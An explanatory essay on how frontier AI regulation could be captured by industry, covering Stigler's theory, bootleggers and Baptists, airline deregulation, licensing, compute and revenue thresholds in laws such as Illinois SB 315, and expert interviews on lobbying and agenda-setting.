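# How AI regulation could do more harm than good: regulatory capture, government competence and the case for regulating anyway

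## What regulatory capture is, and why supporters of AI regulation worry about it

"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and to the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many researchers and politicians want governments to regulate these companies more strictly. Some worry about fraud, lost jobs or unfair decisions by machines. Others worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They focus on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. A very capable system with the wrong aims could do great harm before anyone could stop it.

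A regulation can achieve nothing, or do more harm than good. One way this can happen is regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry influences the people who make or enforce the rules in a way that harms the public. There is a large literature on capture, mostly about railways, airlines, banks and drugs. People who fear advanced AI have as much reason to study it as people who distrust government, because a captured rule can leave the danger in place while the public believes that the government has dealt with it.

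### The kinds of AI rule

Proposals for regulating AI differ mostly in how much power they give to officials. A disclosure rule makes developers tell the public or a regulator about their models and precautions. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, has proposed one that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). An audit rule adds an outside auditor to check a developer's safety claims and practices. Licensing forbids training or releasing a model without official approval, and a pause forbids some or all development for a time. Some proposals fall between these categories. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the US government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky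 models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Many rules apply only above a regulatory threshold, which is a level of computing power, revenue or capability. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

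The EU AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models already apply, and the EU's AI Office has had full powers of investigation and enforcement since 2 August 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The rules for high-risk uses of AI will follow only in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but its states enacted 131 AI bills in 2025, by the count of CCIA, a technology trade group.

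### Stigler's thesis

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, "as a rule", an industry acquires its regulation, and the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. Many economists had assumed instead that governments regulate an industry to protect the public. Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought the same theory could explain them.

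Stigler's argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can ask the state to use that power in four ways: to give it money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), or fix prices. Industries often ask for something other than money, even when cash looks like the best option. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices, when by Stigler's figures $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the refiners just as well. He argued that refiners preferred quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer to the business. From this he hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in any new trunk carriers between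 its creation in 1938 and the time he wrote.

Voters put up with such arrangements because each of them loses so little. Five billion dollars a year came to about $25 for every American, too little to make it worth learning about oil quotas, while a refiner had good reason to follow the matter closely. Voters also cannot vote on each such question. They elect representatives with wide discretion, and an organised industry can concentrate its efforts on those few people.

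Stigler tested the theory on trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight, just as they were beginning to take freight from the railways. In Texas and Louisiana the railways' part in the matter was plain. A truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, could carry 7,000 pounds; a truck that served only one could carry 14,000. For the country as a whole he fitted an equation:

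weight limit = a + b × (trucks on farms) + c × (average length of rail haul) + d × (share of roads with a good surface)

Farmers wanted heavy trucks, so their influence should have raised weight limits. Railways feared trucks most on short hauls, so states with longer rail hauls should have had higher limits. Good roads can bear heavier loads, so they should have gone with higher limits too. All three coefficients had the expected signs. For four-wheel trucks, an extra 100 miles of average rail haul went with a limit nearly 2,900 pounds higher, and the three factors together accounted for half of the variation among 48 states. For six-wheel trucks, they accounted for about a quarter.

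The result is weaker evidence of capture than it looks. In *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, Carrigan and Coglianese point out that sparsely populated states have longer rail hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so a state government that cared only about the public might have set the same limits. They add that the US government deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas within about a decade of Stigler's article, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that industries use regulation to keep rivals out. Stigler's two sets of data, on trucks and on occupational licences, are also far too narrow to support the phrase "as a rule".

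Stigler did not think the largest companies always gain the most from regulation. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Much discussion of capture in AI assumes that the largest companies will write the rules, but that assumption needs separate justification.

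### The broader sense

In most of Stigler's examples the industry wants a strict rule that binds somebody else, but an industry may also want an ineffective rule, or none. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the Commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision of the railways, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, warn against reading too much into this much-quoted letter, which records what one interested observer expected of the Commission and gives no direct evidence of what it did. Still, the letter describes a motive for supporting regulation other than keeping out competitors.

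Later scholars widened the concept to cover such cases. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes one very broad description, by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, of capture as the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any form. By that description, all successful lobbying would count as capture, including lobbying that improves a law. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Weak rules, absent rules and lax enforcement can all qualify, as can the barriers to entry that Stigler described.

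Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators on AI still use "capture" in Stigler's sense. Because others use it more broadly, two people can both warn of capture and want opposite things. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, fears that large AI companies will join sincere safety advocates in supporting strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and it prefers private governance to public regulation. Someone using the broader sense may fear that the same companies will obtain rules too weak to matter, and may conclude that the rules should be stricter.

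### Three cases

Each of the two conditions can hold without the other.

A rule can be bad without being a product of regulatory capture. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, complained at a panel in December 2026 that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do so. If he described the laws correctly, and if companies had no hand in the contradiction, the laws are badly made but not captured. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) uses a separate term, regulatory failure, for an intervention that misses its stated objectives or produces net social harm. The remedy is also different, because better drafting might fix these laws but limits on lobbying would not.

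A good rule is also not capture just because industry wanted it, though it can look like capture. American workplace regulators set limits on cotton dust in textile mills. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noted in 1992 that the large mills stopped asking for changes once they had paid to comply, presumably because the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or broad public support would explain the standard's survival just as well. If the limits protect workers' lungs at a reasonable cost, the first condition for capture is not met, even if the large mills now favor the limits. The same may be true when an AI company backs a disclosure rule because it already publishes its safety protocols.

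*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that a rule may improve safety on balance and still favour incumbents, the companies already established in a market. His example is the American requirement that drug makers prove new drugs are safe and effective, which large firms can afford to do far more easily than small ones.

In the remaining case, industry obtains a weak rule. Experts told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to widen the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Trying is not enough for capture, but if lawmakers raise a threshold because of such lobbying and dangerous models escape scrutiny as a result, both conditions for capture hold, even though nobody has shut out a competitor.

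Capture is often hard to identify in real cases. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law that relies on notices, while lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department were pending. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The change counts as capture only if those requirements served the public and legislators would have kept them without xAI's pressure.

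### Proof and degree

Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute, show that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry acted deliberately and plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They set this standard in response to a habit they trace to Stigler, who held that one should infer a law's purpose from its actual effects. Every policy makes somebody better off, so showing that an industry benefited from a policy is not enough to show capture.

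Requiring proof of intent sets a high bar, and they admit that it will miss some real cases. It will probably miss many in AI, because most information about industry influence never becomes public, as Wei and colleagues note. Even the public interest is in dispute. Their 17 interviews with policy experts produced 14 different goals for AI regulation. Historians are right to demand proof of intent, but a legislator who has to vote on a bill next month may reasonably act on less.

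Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency, and weak when industry influence has reduced a rule's benefits but the rule still does more good than harm. Their edited book examines American agencies from the Food and Drug Administration to the Department of Transportation and finds capture far from complete in each. If AI regulation follows that pattern, capture will more often be a reason to repair a rule than to abolish it.

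Comparing a captured rule only with no rule can be misleading. Olney also valued the railway commission as protection against harsher legislation. A weak AI law might do a little good by itself and still do harm on balance if legislators would otherwise have passed a better one.

*Law Proofing the Future* names features of AI that make capture more likely than in most industries: rapid innovation, companies that know far more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands. These features do not show that capture has happened, and most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think American AI policy was already captured.

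### The "easy" ways

People disagree about how carefully supporters of AI regulation have considered regulatory capture. In April 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed this with several supporters on an online forum. One of them made a common argument for regulation, that it often misfires but a world that does not regulate advanced AI is in even greater danger. Ngo replied that he did not think advocates had thought much about how capture might make existential risk worse, and that he had seen little writing on the subject. He also saw a significant chance that the regulation favoured by the most pessimistic people would lead to catastrophe, either through totalitarian government or because governments would handle alignment worse than companies.

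A policy advocate writing as Orpheus16 disagreed. They said nearly all the serious AI policy people they regularly talked to had considered how regulation could be net negative, at least enough to name the relatively "easy" ways, such as governments being worse at alignment than companies. Ngo accepted this and said that by thinking "very much" he had meant anything beyond cursory brainstorming, such as papers, blog posts or talks.

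The two statements are compatible, but neither is strong evidence about the field, because one is an advocate's impression of a circle of colleagues and the other is a researcher's impression of what he had read. Some of the participants had clearly done more than name regulatory capture as a concern. A former OpenAI employee, for example, feared a selective pause that would spare the large corporations that most needed to pause, and thought a simple pause would be harder to capture than a more complicated rule.

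The example Orpheus16 chose names a failure without explaining how regulation would cause it. Another commenter asked how the absence of regulation would prevent governments from working on AI. The objection has force against a state project that takes over frontier development, because that would take alignment work away from the companies, but very little against a disclosure rule, which leaves the work with them. Analysing a failure means working out which kind of rule would cause it and by what steps, how likely each step is, what the record of AI or of other industries suggests, and whether the outcome would be worse than the one expected without the rule.

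Six possible failures call for that kind of analysis:

- rules that shield incumbents from competitors
- rules that industry weakens or steers to its advantage
- captured auditors, who depend on the companies they check
- misdirected rules, which burden developers and miss the main danger
- displaced development, when AI work moves to places or companies beyond the rules' reach
- government incompetence or abuse, once officials hold power over advanced AI

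## How safety rules can shield large AI companies from competitors

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule burdens its competitors more. Safety rules can have this effect when most of the cost of compliance is fixed, meaning that a developer pays about the same whatever its size. For example, a developer with few customers cannot spend much less money or staff time than a large one on writing a safety plan, keeping records of incidents or hiring an outside auditor.

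### From a fixed cost to fewer competitors

Suppose a rule costs each developer a fixed sum F per year, plus a proportion c of its revenue R. As a share of revenue, the rule then costs

F/R + c

Every company pays the same c. F/R falls as revenue rises, so the advantage of size comes entirely from the fixed part.

The figures in the following example are invented. The rule costs $5 million a year, and each of three companies made a profit of 10 percent of its revenue before the rule.

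| Invented company | Revenue | Profit before the rule | Cost as share of revenue, rule for all | Profit after, rule for all | Cost as share of revenue, rule only above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $20 million | $2 million | 25% | loss of $3 million | 0 |
| Mid-sized challenger | $600 million | $60 million | 0.83% | $55 million | 0.83% |
| Frontier company | $20 billion | $2 billion | 0.025% | $1.995 billion | 0.025% |

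If the rule applies to everyone, the start-up has to close, sell itself to a larger company or charge prices that its customers may not accept. Many such companies would never start, because investors can foresee this and decline to fund them. The damage is hard to measure because companies that were never founded do not appear in statistics.

The frontier company loses 0.25% of its profit, and it may soon earn that back. If having fewer rivals lets it raise prices by 0.1% without losing customers, it takes in another $20 million, four times what the rule costs it.

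That step is the least certain, because losing a few start-ups does not give a company power over prices if several large competitors remain. The R Street Institute reports that the lead in generative AI has passed back and forth among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. A rule would have to shrink that group before customers paid noticeably more. R Street concludes from the same facts that fierce competition gives the leading companies a strong motive to seek protection. Both conclusions can be true, because a company may want protection that a particular rule would not give it.

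Finally, when legislators next revise the rule, they will hear mostly from the companies that survived the first version. Large companies have already paid for lobbyists, lawyers and contacts, as R Street points out, while entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the market have no lobby.

If the rule applied only above $500 million in revenue, the start-up would pay nothing, but the challenger would still pay 33 times as large a share of its revenue as the frontier company. The threshold would also discourage companies just below it from growing. A company with $499 million in revenue makes a profit of $49.9 million. Once it crossed the threshold, it would owe $5 million and would need $549 million in revenue to make the same profit again. A fast-growing AI company would pass through that range in months and hardly notice, but a slow-growing one might prefer to stay below the threshold.

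### Bootleggers and Baptists

Few legislators would openly vote for a law to protect large companies from small ones. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle offered an explanation of how such laws pass anyway. In 1976 he had joined a US government council, where he reviewed proposed regulations. He found that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them.

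Yandle named his theory after two groups that supported American laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they closed legal competitors for one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could state in public for supporting the laws. Yandle later wrote in *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, published by Reason, that regulation lasts especially well when it has both kinds of supporter.

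R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and AI companies as the bootleggers. The two groups do not need to conspire, and the Baptists' moral argument may be correct. One person can also belong to both groups, since an executive may sincerely fear that AI will cause human extinction and also see that a strict rule would help his company. When Yandle applied the theory to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, he said Altman's call for regulation might be altruistic and asked who could know.

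The danger is that sincere safety advocates may care mainly that a rule exists, while a company has good reason to care exactly how it defines compliance. Yandle's oldest example is a provision of Magna Carta that required all cloth woven in England to match the dimensions of London cloth, which suited London's weavers. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that dominant technology companies do something similar when they promote their own internal practices as "best practices". A competitor that builds its systems differently then has to reorganise its work to meet the standard, even if its methods are equally safe.

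Rules can also favour large companies when no company has asked for that. Yandle came to think that regulators try to minimise their own burdens, including the consequences of their mistakes and the work of enforcement. A simple rule that treats everyone alike requires fewer decisions and makes violations easier to spot. He cites a requirement that petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, although a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction much more cheaply. An AI regulator with a small staff would have the same reasons to demand identical paperwork from every developer.

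The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory is weak evidence of capture because it fits almost anything. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, called it a "perhaps novel but crude theory" and noted that scholars had used it to explain things as different as antitrust law and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Showing that a safety rule has both moral and self-interested supporters, without evidence of what the companies did, does not meet the standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss set for capture.

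One way to test whether a company supports a rule in order to burden smaller rivals is to see if it still supports the rule after legislators have exempted them. Illinois's SB 315, a frontier AI law signed in July 2026, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary by a technology vendor, says that the law covers OpenAI and Anthropic and that both supported it. If that is right, they can't have supported it in order to burden start-ups, because it barely does. They may still have wanted to bind competitors of their own size, or to get a mild law before somebody proposed a harsher one.

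### Airlines and privacy law

American airline regulation shows how far a regulator can go to protect existing companies. Stigler used the Civil Aeronautics Board as an example of a regulator controlling entry to an industry. According to the legal publisher FindLaw, the board had admitted no new trunk airline by 1978, although six of the original 16 had disappeared.

Economists estimated what this cost passengers by comparing the Board's fares with those in California, where airlines that flew only within the state were largely free of federal economic regulation. Those airlines charged about half as much as the ones under the Board's control. *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (Jordan, 1975) concluded that the Board had protected airlines from new entrants and allowed domestic fares as much as 50 to 100 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. The GAO, which audits for the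 US Congress, estimated in *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* that travellers could have saved over $1 billion a year between 1969 and 1974 if regulated airlines had operated more like the less regulated ones. These estimates could be somewhat high, because California's routes may have been cheaper to fly for other reasons, such as heavy traffic and good weather.

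The fall in airfares after Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 supports the same conclusion. The magazine *Regulation* reports that the average fare passengers paid per mile, adjusted for inflation, fell 36 percent between 1978 and 1997, from 12.3 cents to 7.9 cents. Better aircraft probably account for some of that drop. In *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, Borenstein and Rose (2014) found little reason to second-guess deregulation, although they saw open questions about the market power of dominant airlines.

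Kaplan and Graham, who were economists at the Civil Aeronautics Board, wrote in *Airline Deregulation Is Working* that the Board deliberately set fares above cost in many markets, which encouraged airlines to provide services that nobody needed. Airlines spent some of the extra revenue on these services instead of keeping it as profit. Companies that cannot compete on price may compete in wasteful ways, so customers can lose much more than the protected companies gain.

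This is strong evidence about one kind of regulation, but people who apply it to AI safety rules often claim more than it shows. The Board directly decided which airlines could fly where and what they could charge. According to the Transportation Research Board, the 1978 law removed the restrictions on entry, prices and routes but did not affect federal safety regulations, and competition then increased sharply. New airlines were therefore able to enter while safety rules remained in force. The main lesson for AI is that a regulator should not have the power to decide how many competitors a market needs.

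Privacy law is a closer parallel, because it sets rules for how companies behave without restricting who may do business. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts how companies collect and share personal data. *Law Proofing the Future* lists several studies of its harm to innovation. One is *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, a 2022 working paper by Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel about apps that left the market or never reached it.

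The loss of apps is what we would expect if the fixed-cost argument is right, but it doesn't establish that the GDPR shielded large companies. Some of the apps may have made their money by using personal data in ways the regulation was meant to stop, in which case losing them is part of the benefit. A fall in the number of apps also doesn't show where the users went. We would also need evidence that large companies gained market share because of the GDPR.

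*Law Proofing the Future* quotes an official assessment of California's 2018 privacy law, in which the state attorney general's office expected small firms to bear a disproportionately high share of the compliance costs. The office made this forecast in 2019, before enforcement began, so it does not show how large the problem turned out to be.

### Licensing

Licensing is the most like the airline system of the common proposals for AI. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*). The agency would also have been able to take licences away. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed licensing soon afterwards and compared it to a driving licence.

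Yandle objected in Reason that a company in Altman's position could help set the standards that the agency would then apply to everyone else. He also worried about regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products with regulators and advisers. He thought companies could use them to learn what their competitors were developing and form a cartel under government supervision. His argument rests on incentives, and he does not show that any AI sandbox has worked this way.

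Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), by a group of legal scholars and computer scientists, raises a similar concern from a less hostile starting point. It notes that licensing would require a dedicated agency and clear standards for testing models before release, which would take months or years to set up. It warns that, at worst, licensing could burden developers with fewer resources and concentrate the market in a handful of rich companies. The paper says licensing could also impede useful safety research, which should concern people who support it for the sake of safety. It adds that many of these problems also affect registration, disclosure and audit rules.

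Delay can hurt a small company more than fees do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that approval takes six months and a start-up with no other product spends $3 million a month. It loses $18 million before its first sale. A frontier company waits just as long, but it can keep selling its previous model.

Altman's proposal included a threshold, "a certain scale of capabilities", which critics of his testimony often leave out. Small developers with weak models would not have needed a licence. But under a capability threshold, a rival needs a licence at about the time its model becomes good enough to compete with the leaders. If capability is also what makes a model dangerous, legislators cannot fully separate the safety rule from the barrier to entry. They can still give the agency less room to protect incumbents by letting it consider only whether a model is safe, and not whether the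 public needs another one.

### Limits on open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Such models compete with those that companies run on their own servers and sell access to, and they let start-ups build products without paying for a large training run.

Some safety rules would be easy to follow for a company that runs its models on its own servers but impossible for an open-weight developer. For example, if a rule required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, OpenAI or Google could switch theirs off, but a developer that had published its model's parameters could not recall the copies. Exempting that developer from fees or paperwork would not help, because the obstacle is how it releases its models.

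The same fact also supports a serious safety argument for such a rule, because a developer can't stop people from using a published model to build weapons. Whether the rule is worth having depends on how dangerous the models are. Even if it is, it might still send customers to the companies that keep their models closed.

The clearest example of an incumbent seeking restrictions in this area is a letter that OpenAI sent to the US government in March 2025. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, OpenAI described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as "state-controlled" and recommended that the United States ban its models. Two months earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, which R Street cites as evidence that newcomers could still challenge the leaders. The sequence fits Yandle's theory, with national security as the moral cause. But the letter is weak evidence about open-weight rules in general, because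 it concerned one company's models and OpenAI may have had real security concerns about them.

Under SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers can publish a frontier model's parameters but must provide a transparency report, as they must for any other release. This is because the law's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify and copy. Large developers must also explain how they protect the parameters of unreleased models from theft or tampering, but this requirement does not stop them from publishing those parameters.

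### Whether training costs already keep small companies out

A common reply is that start-ups cannot afford to build frontier models anyway. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry did not apply to an industry of billion-dollar training runs. This is plausible for companies at the very top, because a $5 million compliance bill adds half a percent to the cost of a billion-dollar training run, and hardly anyone would abandon the project over it.

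Research in the 1960s found no evidence that large airlines had lower costs than small ones, so small airlines had a real chance once the Board stopped refusing newcomers. An AI start-up would still need a billion dollars to compete, even if every AI regulation were abolished.

The reply does not hold for companies that can compete without such a training run, for example by adapting an open-weight model, building a smaller model for a single industry, or finding a cheaper way to train. For these companies, compliance could be a large part of the cost of entry, and they are the newcomers that might bring prices down. The reply also fails if a rule covers cheap models, or if it falls on the ten or so companies just behind the leaders, which can pay for training but have much less revenue to cover the other costs.

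Only three of the 17 experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of those three doubted that it mattered. This suggests that shielding incumbents was not the main form of capture in early 2024, when the interviews took place, but it is weaker evidence about later years. One of the two doubters argued that AI companies were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not succeeded in selling their products. That reason no longer applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, if Carahsoft is right that both now exceed the $500 million threshold in Illinois. The experts also could not examine how rules for general-purpose AI affected competition, because nobody had yet enforced any in the United States, Britain or the EU.

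### What thresholds protect, and for how long

The other main reply is that legislators can exempt small companies, as several have done. Illinois's SB 315 uses two tests, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a summary for the law firm Skadden by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). A "frontier developer" trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. The frontier AI laws of California and New York use the same revenue threshold.

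A developer that meets only the computing test has light duties. It must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them, report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish a full safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, file a disclosure statement and pay for an independent audit every year. Only they pay the fees that cover the state's costs. Because affiliates count towards a developer's size, a large company cannot escape the heavier duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

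This removes most of the start-up's problem in the worked example, but it does less for a company that has just crossed the threshold. Like the invented compliance cost, the maximum penalties are the same whatever the company's size, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million penalty is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the threshold and 0.015 percent for one with $20 billion.

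The computing test will also cover more companies over time, because its threshold is fixed while computing power becomes cheaper and more plentiful every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, says that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated the total future computing power available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes, following trends from 2017 to 2023. It forecast with 90 percent confidence that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and that between 103 and 306 would exceed 10^25, the lower threshold used in the EU AI Act. The paper considers its central estimates more likely to be too low than too high, because the database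 it used leaves out some models.

The effect of a computing threshold on small companies depends on whether the law also has a revenue test. In Illinois, a small company whose model passes 10^26 operations in 2028 will have to publish a short report and disclose incidents, which it can probably afford. Under a rule with only a computing threshold, the same company would have to meet every requirement that applies to the largest developers. Such a rule could cover five rich companies when legislators pass it and dozens of poorer ones a few years later, even if nobody lobbies to change it.

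The revenue threshold is a fixed sum too, and inflation will slowly lower it in real terms. SB 315 requires the state's emergency management agency to report every year from 2029 and to recommend any changes to the law, but legislators would have to pass them. By then, the companies already above the threshold may have little interest in raising it to exempt a new competitor.

Exempting companies by revenue can exempt dangerous models, because a company with little revenue can still train one, especially as training gets cheaper. The findings of a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly said that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. If Illinois extends the full duties to those companies, it will face the start-up's $5 million problem again, unless somebody else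 pays for the audit.

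## How companies can weaken or steer the rules

An industry may try to get a weak rule, an exemption or no rule at all, instead of strict rules that burden its competitors.

### What a weakened rule looks like

In Wei and colleagues' classification, industry can weaken the text of a rule, its enforcement or the agency behind it. Legislators may exempt certain companies or define the regulated products narrowly. Regulators may leave a strict rule unenforced. One expert told Wei and colleagues that technology companies had broken some rules for as long as ten years because enforcers did not understand what was happening. The expert's example was racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook. A legislature can also underfund an agency or give it a second mission that conflicts with the first.

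A weak rule can be as bad as none if it displaces a better one, as when a mild federal law overrides stricter state laws. The headline of *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, a Tech Policy Press opinion piece, calls weak regulation as bad as none, which is too strong as a general claim.

A weak rule can also do harm by putting the duties on the wrong companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models AI development as a game between a company that creates a general-purpose model and specialists who adapt it to particular uses. A regulator first sets a minimum safety standard for one or both. The creator then chooses how safe and capable to make its model, before the specialists take over. In this game, a weak standard that binds only the specialists can make the technology less safe than no standard would. A plausible reason is that the creator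 spends less on safety when it knows the specialists must make up the difference. Suitable standards for both the creator and the specialists improve safety and performance in the game.

A game-theory model shows that an outcome is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens. This one is relevant because three of the experts that Wei and colleagues interviewed said companies were pushing lawmakers to regulate individual uses of AI instead of general-purpose models. If lawmakers agreed and set a low standard, they would create the situation in the model.

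### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues looked for evidence of industry influence by interviewing people who might have seen it. Kevin Wei held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. He spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five researchers, six people from American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four from think tanks in the EU and Britain. (One interview was with a group, so he spoke to slightly more than 17 people.) He did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. He showed the interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

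| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | lobby, meet officials and testify | 13 |
| Academic capture | influence researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | benefit from deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
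| Media capture | influence journalists and what they publish | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Most did not think US policy was captured yet, but many worried about how much influence industry already had. Wei and colleagues warn that calling a policy captured while legislators are still debating it can be premature and counterproductive.

The table shows how many experts thought each channel was important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. Experts may also have named some channels only because Wei's list reminded them. Leaving out developers' employees avoided self-serving denials but also excluded the people who knew best what the companies wanted.

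### Lobbying, donations and jobs

Lobbying is the most familiar way for companies to influence rules. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. One interviewee said elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. Much lobbying goes through trade associations, which can make the views of their largest members look like an industry consensus. In one staffer's experience, these associations generally opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI.

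Lobbyists can weaken a bill without defeating it. In 2024 the AI Alliance, a coalition whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle, asked California legislators to add exceptions for open-source models throughout SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI. Yew and Judge (2025) point out in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that the exceptions would have freed developers of open models from many of the bill's original requirements.

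Donations can influence politicians who never receive any. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Legislators who read it that way had a reason to avoid the subject before anyone spent money against them. Four of the experts thought donations and gifts were important at the time, and another expected them to become so.

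The "revolving door" is the movement of staff between government and industry. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a public policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from outside experts. The former aide may have helped Microsoft get the second seat, but the company's size and its partnership with OpenAI could also explain it.

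The prospect of a job in industry may influence regulators more than having worked there before. One expert predicted that companies would compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules, which gives the people writing them a reason not to make enemies in the industry. Others thought the revolving door was not yet a major problem. Governments also need people who understand AI, and many of those people have worked for AI companies. Companies help pay for some technically trained congressional staff. A former staffer said that technical expertise sometimes makes extreme regulation less likely, which could reflect industry bias or better judgment.

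### Information and deference

Companies that set the agenda can influence a law before anyone drafts it. The experts' main example was the claim that the United States must avoid regulating general-purpose AI in order to win an arms race with China. Policymakers who accept this claim will see safety rules as concessions to China. Companies can also steer the discussion towards technical details. The former staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military on the basis of its own statistics, which outsiders can't match or check.

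Withholding information makes such claims harder to dispute. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed less about the model than it had about earlier ones, although other developers still published such details. OpenAI may have wanted mainly to keep the details from competitors, but regulators also knew less about the model as a result.

Officials can defer to technical experts without anyone acting dishonestly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that capture often arises from ordinary contact between officials and companies, because officials in a complex technical field find it hard not to defer to people who know far more. One of Wei's experts described company executives who dismissed outside critics as old and out of touch, and who said the engineers who build AI aren't worried about it because they understand how it works.

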